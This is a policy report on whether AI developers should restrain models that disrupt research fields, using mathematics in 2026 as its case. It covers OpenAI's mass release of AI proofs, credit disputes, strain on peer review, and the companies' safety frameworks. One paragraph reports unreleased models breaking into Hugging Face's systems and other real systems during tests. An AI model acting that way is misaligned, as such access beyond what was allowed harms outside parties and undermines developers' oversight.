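# Should AI developers hold back models that disrupt a field, and who should pay for the disruption?

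## What can an AI developer hold back, and from whom?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a broad collection of new results on open problems in mathematics, produced by one of its unreleased AI models. According to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. OpenAI had taken advice on how to publish the results from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people could work on understanding the results.

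AI models can now do in hours some of the work that research communities, professions and hobbies existed to do. Should the companies that build these models hold something back for the sake of those communities, or should the communities adapt? And who should pay for the disruption? Mathematics is the best documented case so far, but the same questions apply to many other fields.

In this report, a *developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An *affected field* is a research discipline, profession or volunteer community whose work a model can suddenly do, or can flood with more output than its members can read. An *internal model* is one that a developer uses but has not made available to outsiders. *Restraint* is a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo something it could otherwise do, and it matters a good deal what that something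 is.

### The model, its results and its use

People who ask a developer to hold something back usually mean a model. A *model release* makes a model available to outsiders, either as a service that runs on the developer's computers or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. A developer can restrict a service later if problems arise, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

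A developer can also hold back what the model has produced. The October release was a *results release* without a model release. OpenAI published the papers, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. It could have held back any of these. The statistics probably deserve more attention than they get, because readers can't tell from a list of successes how often the model failed.

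The computer-checkable versions are *formal proofs*. An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument in prose and symbols, written for trained readers who can fill in small gaps. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a programming language such as Lean so that a program can check them all. This helps when a proof comes from an internal model, because outsiders can run the checker even though they can't question or rerun the model. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the paper, and the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true or why it matters.

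Then there is use. A developer can decline to run its model on a field's open problems at all, or run it only on problems that people in the field have put forward. This kind of restraint is the hardest to observe, because outsiders learn what a company has tried only if the company tells them. It also gets in the way of the developer's own work. OpenAI defends the continued testing of its internal models on mathematics and other sciences as a way to build better tools for those sciences, and a solved open problem may simply fall out of such a test. (Whether the test needs problems that people are working on right now is less obvious. A developer could use hard problems whose answers only the problem-setters know.)

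A developer can decide separately whether to release a model, publish its results and use it internally. If it keeps the model private but publishes the results, a field can change very quickly, as mathematics did. If it releases the model but publishes nothing, outsiders will produce their own results, each with their own standards for checking and credit. If it keeps both the model and the results private but continues to use the model, a doctoral student may spend two years on a problem the company has already solved.

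The best-known protest from within an affected field is mostly about results and how models are used. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement on what they called a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of their discipline. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reported their complaints that companies race to solve the most famous open problems to show what their models can do, and that the "mass production" of AI-generated proofs endangers a human culture whose purpose is understanding. A company could not meet either complaint just by keeping its best model private, because it could still use the model internally to compete for famous problems and mass-produce proofs, then publish the proofs.

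Someone can consistently want less private use of a model and more public access to it. For example, a mathematician might object that a company with a private model reaches the great problems before anyone else has had a chance at them. She might ask OpenAI to stop running its internal model on open problems and also to give that model to every mathematics department in the world. Both requests would shrink the head start that bothers her, though they look contradictory on a single scale from "closed" to "open".

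### Holding back from some people and not from others

A developer can usually release a model to some people and hold it back from others. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. It planned a broader release afterwards. This is a simple form of *staged release*, in which a developer makes a model available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with time to observe between steps. A developer worried about a field rather than national security could give members of that field access first.

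After releasing a model, a developer can also restrict some users more than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for users the company trusts.

Discussions of release tend to overlook the developer's own staff. Security again provides a written precedent for restricting them. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry adopt an internal usage policy for models that could automate the work of top research teams in sensitive areas, and back it with controls that not even the chief executive could bypass. The purpose is to keep an insider from causing a catastrophe, but restraint in use would require the same kind of rule, one that limits what a company may do with a model nobody else has. Anthropic evidently thinks developers can write and enforce such rules.

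### Misuse, accidents and tools that work

Most thinking about when to hold back a model concerns two kinds of harm other than disruption: *misuse*, where someone uses the model to cause harm on purpose, and *accidents*, where the model causes harm by doing something its developer did not intend. Both concerns appear in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an August Axios report on changes to OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, which is largely a worry about misuse. Another of its unreleased models had accidentally broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI responded in part by pausing one kind of training for two weeks and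 keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

Disruption of a field is different because it can happen without malice or malfunction. Someone asks a model for a proof, the model produces a correct one, and the person publishes it. There is no bug to fix, and a better model will disrupt the field more. Filters like those Anthropic uses against weapons requests are also a poor fit. Requests for help with a nerve agent differ from most legitimate chemistry questions often enough to make a filter worthwhile, but the request that takes a research problem away from a mathematician is the same request that gives the world a theorem.

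The boundary is sometimes unclear. A stream of plausible but wrong proofs would burden the people who have to check them, and one could fairly call that a malfunction. But large numbers of correct proofs also burden these people, which is a harder case for anyone who thinks better models will solve the problem.

Economists call a cost or benefit an *externality* when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a cost, and bees that pollinate a neighbour's orchard are the textbook example of a benefit. The October release produced both kinds. OpenAI decided what to publish and when, with advice from a group of nine, but the effects reached mathematicians everywhere. The same mathematician may well lose the problem at the centre of her thesis and gain a result she needs for her next paper.

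In both accidents and disruption, keeping a model inside the company has not been enough to contain its effects. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and so was the model behind the October results.

### What the safety frameworks count as harm

The large developers already have written procedures, which they call safety frameworks, for deciding when to hold a model back. Each framework names certain harms, sets levels of capability at which those harms become likely, and ties safeguards to those levels. Would any of these frameworks require a developer to hold back a model to protect a field from disruption?

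OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm would be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or beyond repair.

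Disruption of a field meets more of this test's criteria than one might expect, but it still fails. The causal path is clear, mathematical ability is relatively easy to measure, and nobody in 2021 could produce proofs of new theorems with three hours of computing each. Pure mathematics is too small to meet the severity criterion, because it does not have hundreds of billions of dollars to lose, but a large profession might meet it. If a million people each lost $50,000 a year for four years, they would lose $200 billion in total, although customers would gain part of that through lower prices, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would count it as damage at all. The main barrier is then the last criterion, that the harm be sudden or irremediable. Fields mostly decline over years, and money or new institutions can repair some of the loss. A critic could reply that a broken tradition of training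 does not come back, which would make the harm irremediable. That is a serious reply, but judging it requires evidence about how fields recover, which the framework does not provide.

Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting this document in August, but the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with its new models on 17 November, still follows the same three categories. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both new models rate Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity, and OpenAI launched both anyway. A high rating does not by itself keep a model off the market, because the framework makes release depend on whether OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient.

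Anthropic's policy comes closest, in its wording, to covering the disruption of a field. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains", for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. That description sounds like mathematics in 2026, but the threshold covers only domains where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The effect on researchers is not a criterion. The policy is about catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

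Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a similar scope. It sets out protocols for "severe risks" from the high-impact capabilities of Google's models. The February 2025 version covered misuse and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the latest revision merged the risks from misaligned models with those from automated machine-learning research. None of these categories covers disruption of an outside field. The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

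All three companies do watch for the point at which their models can take over the work of one research community, their own. OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, and GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level. The companies watch for this because AI research might outpace human oversight, and nobody at them is proposing to slow down to protect AI researchers' careers.

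Developers choose which harms to list, and the lists differ even within one company. OpenAI decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Yet "harmful manipulation" appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) includes lost work in "workforce and economic transition", which it places under resilience in a changing world rather than safety.

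The closest thing to a commitment to an affected field is in the October announcement, where OpenAI promised to act on feedback from the community and to update its standards for future disclosures of major scientific advances. The promise includes no threshold or test. A developer that holds back for the sake of a field decides case by case, at its own discretion.

### Hold back, adapt, or release and pay

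Some people think developers should delay or limit the model, its results or its use until the field has had time to prepare. Others think developers should release what they have and fields should adapt by changing how they train people, check work and give credit. A middle position is that developers may release what they have if they help pay for the disruption and follow the field's norms on matters such as citation, exposition and correction.

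## What happened when AI models began solving mathematics' open problems?

In 2021, AI systems still struggled with word problems from primary school (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture, and in November the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. Between May and November, OpenAI changed how it published such results more than once, usually after mathematicians had complained.

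### One conjecture in May

The May problem is about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart, for a given number of points. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than a square grid, where the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do clearly better. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space, where special symmetries put many pairs at the same distance, and then flattened the lattice onto the plane. The model did not show that its arrangement was the best possible, and the mathematician Will Sawin has already improved on it.

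OpenAI handled this result carefully, privately asking Sawin, Daniel Litt, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians who knew the area to check the proof. By August the company could list five papers that built on the work, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. So this single surprising theorem entered the literature much as one proved by a human would have.

### What the Leiden Declaration asked for

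Many mathematicians were already worried about what would come next. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. The meeting led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello and 13 colleagues published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

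The declaration describes several threats. Models produce plausible but wrong arguments, which put more pressure on peer review. They also reproduce ideas from the published literature without citing the people who had them. Companies time their announcements to suit the market, publishing results in press releases and blog posts before outsiders can evaluate them. Researchers may also start to choose questions because a machine can answer them, rather than because experts think they are deep.

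The declaration makes modest requests of companies. Its signatories observe that mathematicians have a recognised role in academic and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. They ask that employees be free to speak openly about corporate policies, and that collaborations between mathematicians and industry at least meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another. Those standards include disclosing tools and computing resources, actively trying to find and credit earlier work, and publishing in peer-reviewed venues. The declaration also says that nobody should use mathematical papers as training data without consent.

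It does not ask any company to withhold a model, delay a result or stop testing its models on open problems. It comes closest to recommending restraint when it advises individual mathematicians to consider whether the discipline's values are worth a delay in getting results. By the end of September, leading mathematicians were asking companies for much more.

### Ten results for $2,000

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map defined by polynomials has an inverse. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its planned next major model. They included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups and the algebras built from them, and a theorem about quantum games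 that researchers had wanted for years.

The most repeated figure was the cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives roughly $2,000 as the total price of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, needed to find all ten solutions, or about $200 per result. Noam Brown of OpenAI said explicitly that the figure was for all ten combined, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026). In a blog post of 1 August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) instead understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, and complained that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

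Willison's complaint still applies. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. The $2,000 excludes those attempts, the cost of training Astra, and the labour of the people who helped turn its arguments into manuscripts. The useful number for estimating how fast a field will run through its open problems is the cost per solved problem, including failed attempts, but OpenAI did not give enough information to calculate it.

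Some of these results may not have depended on the unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Alpöge gave Claude Fable the same ten problems and had solved five of them within 24 hours. Alpöge said the model worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access. People also got Fable and OpenAI's Sol to prove the existence of non-sofic groups, one of the ten results, through their ordinary chat interfaces. Mowshowitz's explanation is that models could already solve problems nobody had thought to give them, and that people learned from Astra's successes which ones to try. If he is right, keeping Astra private would have delayed some of these results only until somebody gave the problems to another model.

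### Who gets the credit?

Within days, mathematicians found that two of the most exciting results were less original than they first looked. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the model presented the argument as its own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller said that OpenAI was showing no regard for earlier work and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

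The complaint about non-sofic groups was milder. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite groups can approximate in a certain way. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic until Astra showed that at least one is not. The key step in its proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that these papers showed people had been making progress, whereas OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit others' ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument creative and elementary.

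OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the wording of its announcement. That seems a reasonable response to a missing citation, a mistake human authors also make. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company knowing where it came from, whereas a human author usually remembers which papers she has read. This makes Miller's charge of deliberate misconduct harder to support from the missing reference alone, but it also makes the problem likely to recur.

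Some people did get warning. A colleague sent Henry Yuen a write-up of the model's proof of the quantum games theorem a couple of days before the announcement. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016 and had always meant to return to the stronger one. He found that the model's proof began where his paper had stopped.

A disagreement about authorship lay behind the missing citations. The Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories but argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was produced. The company accepted responsibility for the proof's correctness and credited its system with the arguments. I suspect many mathematicians would say that honesty supports both positions, which is partly why the dispute continued.

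### Navier–Stokes and the priority dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

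On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found it. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had also seen a jump in the performance of a model in training since 28 August, so they set it to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups of agents. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a formal proof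 in Lean took another 17 hours.

This effort was very different from August's. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's costs for an internal model may be quite different. At the public price, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million.

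Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working towards a solution to the same problem. They had shown that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force, building on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and with a lot of help from AI models. They had checked their proof in Lean, but Buckmaster found the models' written explanation barely readable, and Scientific American reported that the pair were working through it step by step to make it easier to follow. They announced their result in a hurry. OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

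Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then turned to forcing, a part of the problem that most researchers had ignored. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says it contacted the pair after finishing its proof and offered a joint announcement. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem.

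The methods don't settle whether information leaked. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the company's model had solved its version of Euler by totally different means, but Scientific American reported that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A leak would explain the similarity, but OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa suggested a similar approach. Only OpenAI can inspect the agents' messages and the training data, so outsiders have to take the company's word on whether researchers can safely use a developer's tools on unpublished work, the question that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put at the centre of the dispute.

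Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a rumour was enough to change the race. In August, Alpöge solved half of OpenAI's problems in a day once he knew they were solvable. In September, OpenAI heard that someone had solved a Millennium problem, and OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on it within the week. Mathematicians have always gossiped about each other's progress, but a rival department could never respond on that scale.

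### From protest to an advisory group

The 25 Fields Medallists published their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. It went further than the Leiden Declaration by opposing companies' race to solve famous problems, even if they cited every source correctly. Mathematicians also founded the Association for Human Mathematics in 2026.

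OpenAI, meanwhile, had a growing number of unpublished proofs and needed to decide what to do with them. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They preferred not to belong to the company, so with OpenAI's agreement they formed an independent group and invited others to join. By 21 September this had become AGMAI, which has no power over any company's decisions. AGMAI says its members take no payment for the work, that it will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and that it will publish its recommendations.

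Some of the group's members had taken part in the earlier events. Gowers had helped to check the unit distance proof in May, and Ulrike Tillmann, as vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, had written its endorsement of the Leiden Declaration. The group's first task was narrow and urgent. It had to advise OpenAI on how to publish a large number of significant results that OpenAI had already produced, without having been asked beforehand whether OpenAI should produce them.

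AGMAI issued its guidelines at the end of September, after hearing from hundreds of researchers. OpenAI rejected a request in the guidelines to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company said it had given its model about 4,000 research problems during testing, a figure that also appears in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues reviewed the collection over the following days. By their count, OpenAI described 63% of the problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find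 by searching, whereas a general proof usually needs an argument.

The best-known result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 lie on the line down its middle, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the strip's edges that narrow as you go up. The model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by roughly *x*^(7/8) at most. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal.

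About 156 of the results (42%) came with formal proofs. On 10 October Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is a small concern for the zeta result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check.

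On 7 October, a day after releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more. Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at the frontier, and 17 corrections in 722 manuscripts is not many. But four days is not long to read 722 manuscripts, so the results without formal proofs could contain many more errors.

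The way the three manuscripts failed is more worrying than their number. Many papers in the release build on others in it. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. When people publish over several years, others usually have time to test the first result before much depends on it, but these papers all came out on the same day.

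OpenAI disclosed less about its methods than about its results. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of what the model did. The procedure seems to have been simple. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta theorem was an exception, and probably took much more computing than the average.

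The costs of the three OpenAI efforts are hard to compare, because each published figure covers something different:

| Effort | Results | Computing | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Ten results | About $2,000 in total at Sol prices | Finding the ten solutions |
| September | Navier–Stokes and unforced Euler | 300 billion tokens, or $15 million at GPT-6 Astra prices | All problems attempted |
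| October | 372 results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, very roughly $100 to $1,000 | The average published result |

Leech and colleagues estimated the dollar range for October. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. That is several times the headline cost, but still far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one problem.

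### Why 9.3% is a strange number

If OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, the model's success rate was 9.3%, or about 5.9% if only the problems OpenAI described as fully solved are counted. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement had put the rate at 45%. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have produced 1,800 results.

It is not clear why the two figures differ so much, but there are three likely explanations. The 45% may come from a smaller or easier set of problems, or from runs with more computing, since three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses a tiny fraction of the computing OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Or OpenAI may have counted differently in October, leaving out results that were already known, too minor to publish or not yet ready. If that last explanation accounts for much of the gap, the company still holds many unpublished solutions,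 and a mathematician choosing a problem today has no way to know which problems they cover.

The difference affects how a field should prepare. If a model solves one problem in eleven, most research projects are safe for now, although researchers can't tell which ones. If it solves nearly half, a doctoral student who picks a well-known problem faces a nearly even chance that a company could solve it in an afternoon.

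### From October to December

In its October announcement, OpenAI said it was working to responsibly release the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is unclear whether that is the same model, a descendant of it or something else.

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation ("The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", November 2026). One is about linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under many simple constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a set of shops from a set of warehouses. OpenAI's model found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects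 any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The conjecture is false, and the disproof has passed Lean's checks.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came in November, less than two months after October's 7/8 theorem. The number theorist Frank Calegari had called that theorem an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. At least one follow-up paper appeared within days of the theorem's release. Anyone who had started a longer project based on the theorem had only weeks before the full proof came out.

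Anthropic published the next famous result on 2 December, in a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem ("Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the one containing only zero. The answer is no. An internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. The paper is signed by Claude, six months after the Leiden Declaration asked that credit for mathematics stay with people.

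## What does disruption cost a research field, and what has been measured?

Mathematicians wanted most of the theorems that AI models proved in 2026. But when many proofs arrive suddenly, they can make it harder for people in a research field to do their other work, such as checking and explaining each other's results, sharing half-finished ideas and training students.

Only a few of these costs have been measured. arXiv, the free website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before peer review, counts its submissions. The research group Epoch AI has counted the mathematics papers that acknowledge AI. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs about their work and plans. The evidence on unreadable proofs, missing credit and secrecy comes mostly from individual accounts,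 and job loss is still a prediction.

### Checking and explaining

Until recently, at least one person usually understood a new proof. Its author had spent months on the argument, caught most of the mistakes along the way and could answer questions about it in a seminar. An AI model can produce a proof that no one yet understands.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the Fields Medallists who signed the September statement, divides mathematical problem-solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digestion is what people do to absorb a correct proof, such as giving talks and writing surveys and textbooks. Tao argues that proofs, once scarce, are becoming abundant, while verification and digestion haven't kept up. He saw an early sign of this in First Proof, a challenge that drew many more plausible solutions than experts or software could readily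 check.

Software can take over much of the verification. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude for about six weeks on a formal proof of a more general statement. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines long, and members of the Lean community independently compiled it and confirmed that it passes. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started writing a version for humans.

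Proofs that models write in prose can also be hard to follow. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* that the best models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and hurry through the hard ones. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected short signed reactions to the October release in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In one, Henry Wilton said he had found more than a dozen problems he cared about in the release. His first look suggested that the papers varied wildly in quality, and he expected that checking and digesting them would take months.

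If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 722 manuscripts, all of them would take about 30 years of full-time work. That isn't much for mathematics as a whole, but only a few people can read any given paper properly, and some of them, like Wilton, may be needed for a dozen papers at once.

People can't always avoid this work by ignoring the papers. One survey respondent described a fully AI-generated paper closely related to their project. They needed to understand it to be sure they weren't repeating its results, but they couldn't work out what the main theorem meant, and none of the human authors could explain it. Their project had been stuck for several weeks.

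This is an externality as defined earlier, since the person who generates a proof leaves much of the work to people who had no say. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a satirical post by a particle physicist, mocks OpenAI for leaving others the tedious and unprestigious job of finding out whether its papers are correct. That criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI supplied formal proofs for about 42% of the October results. But Gambhir also complains that nobody had taken the time to make the papers comprehensible, and that applies to the formally checked results too.

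### Too many papers to filter

Editors and moderators face the same imbalance. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reported in June that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, but gave no figures for any journal. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told Sloman that AI could be extremely helpful but that the "huge mess" around it was starting to outweigh the benefits.

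arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to 闻 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The monthly total took eight years to double, then about two to double again. arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, where authors slice one project into several, and Gault (2026) reported that its moderators were struggling to keep up. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, counting rejected ones. The total for October still rose to about 42,000 (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)). The limit may have prevented a larger rise, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

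These counts cover every subject on arXiv, so they are weak evidence about mathematics. Submissions on artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years, while the other categories roughly doubled. Much of the growth may also be ordinary research that people wrote up faster with a model's help, in which case moderators are doing extra work to handle useful papers.

The best figure for mathematics alone comes from Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. The share had risen from only 4% in April. In August, 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise was very fast, but it shows only what authors admit. Part of it may be candour, since the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians in June to disclose their use of AI. On the other hand, one survey respondent doubted that colleagues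 were telling the truth about how much they used it.

Better models won't necessarily make the filtering easier. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, points to a warning that the next mathematical paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers, will turn out correct proofs. An editor can reject a false theorem once somebody has found the mistake, but has to decide whether a correct one deserves anyone's attention. Lean can check the proof but can't help with that decision.

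### Ideas used without credit

The sphere-packing proof in August showed that a model can reuse an idea from a published paper without anyone noticing where it came from. Mathematicians care about this partly out of pride, but also because readers use citations to find fuller explanations, and hiring committees use them as evidence that other people found an idea useful.

The same process can also help the person whose idea a model uses. Roman Sauer's favourite technique is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat up close) with an object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised it in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that, in his view, could hardly be less related. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. If the papers cite him properly, people in two more areas will learn about his technique. If a model used a postdoc's technique just as widely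 without a citation, the postdoc would get no credit.

Some mathematicians now have mixed feelings about publishing openly. Wilton objects that AI companies built valuable products on reasoning that mathematicians had shared for free. One survey respondent wanted to let people read their preprints for free without consenting to their use as training data.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI proofs leave out an important source. Experts could do so by tracing the key steps in a random sample of AI proofs back to earlier work. They would need a sample of human proofs for comparison, because human authors also forget sources.

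### Could mathematics run out of good problems?

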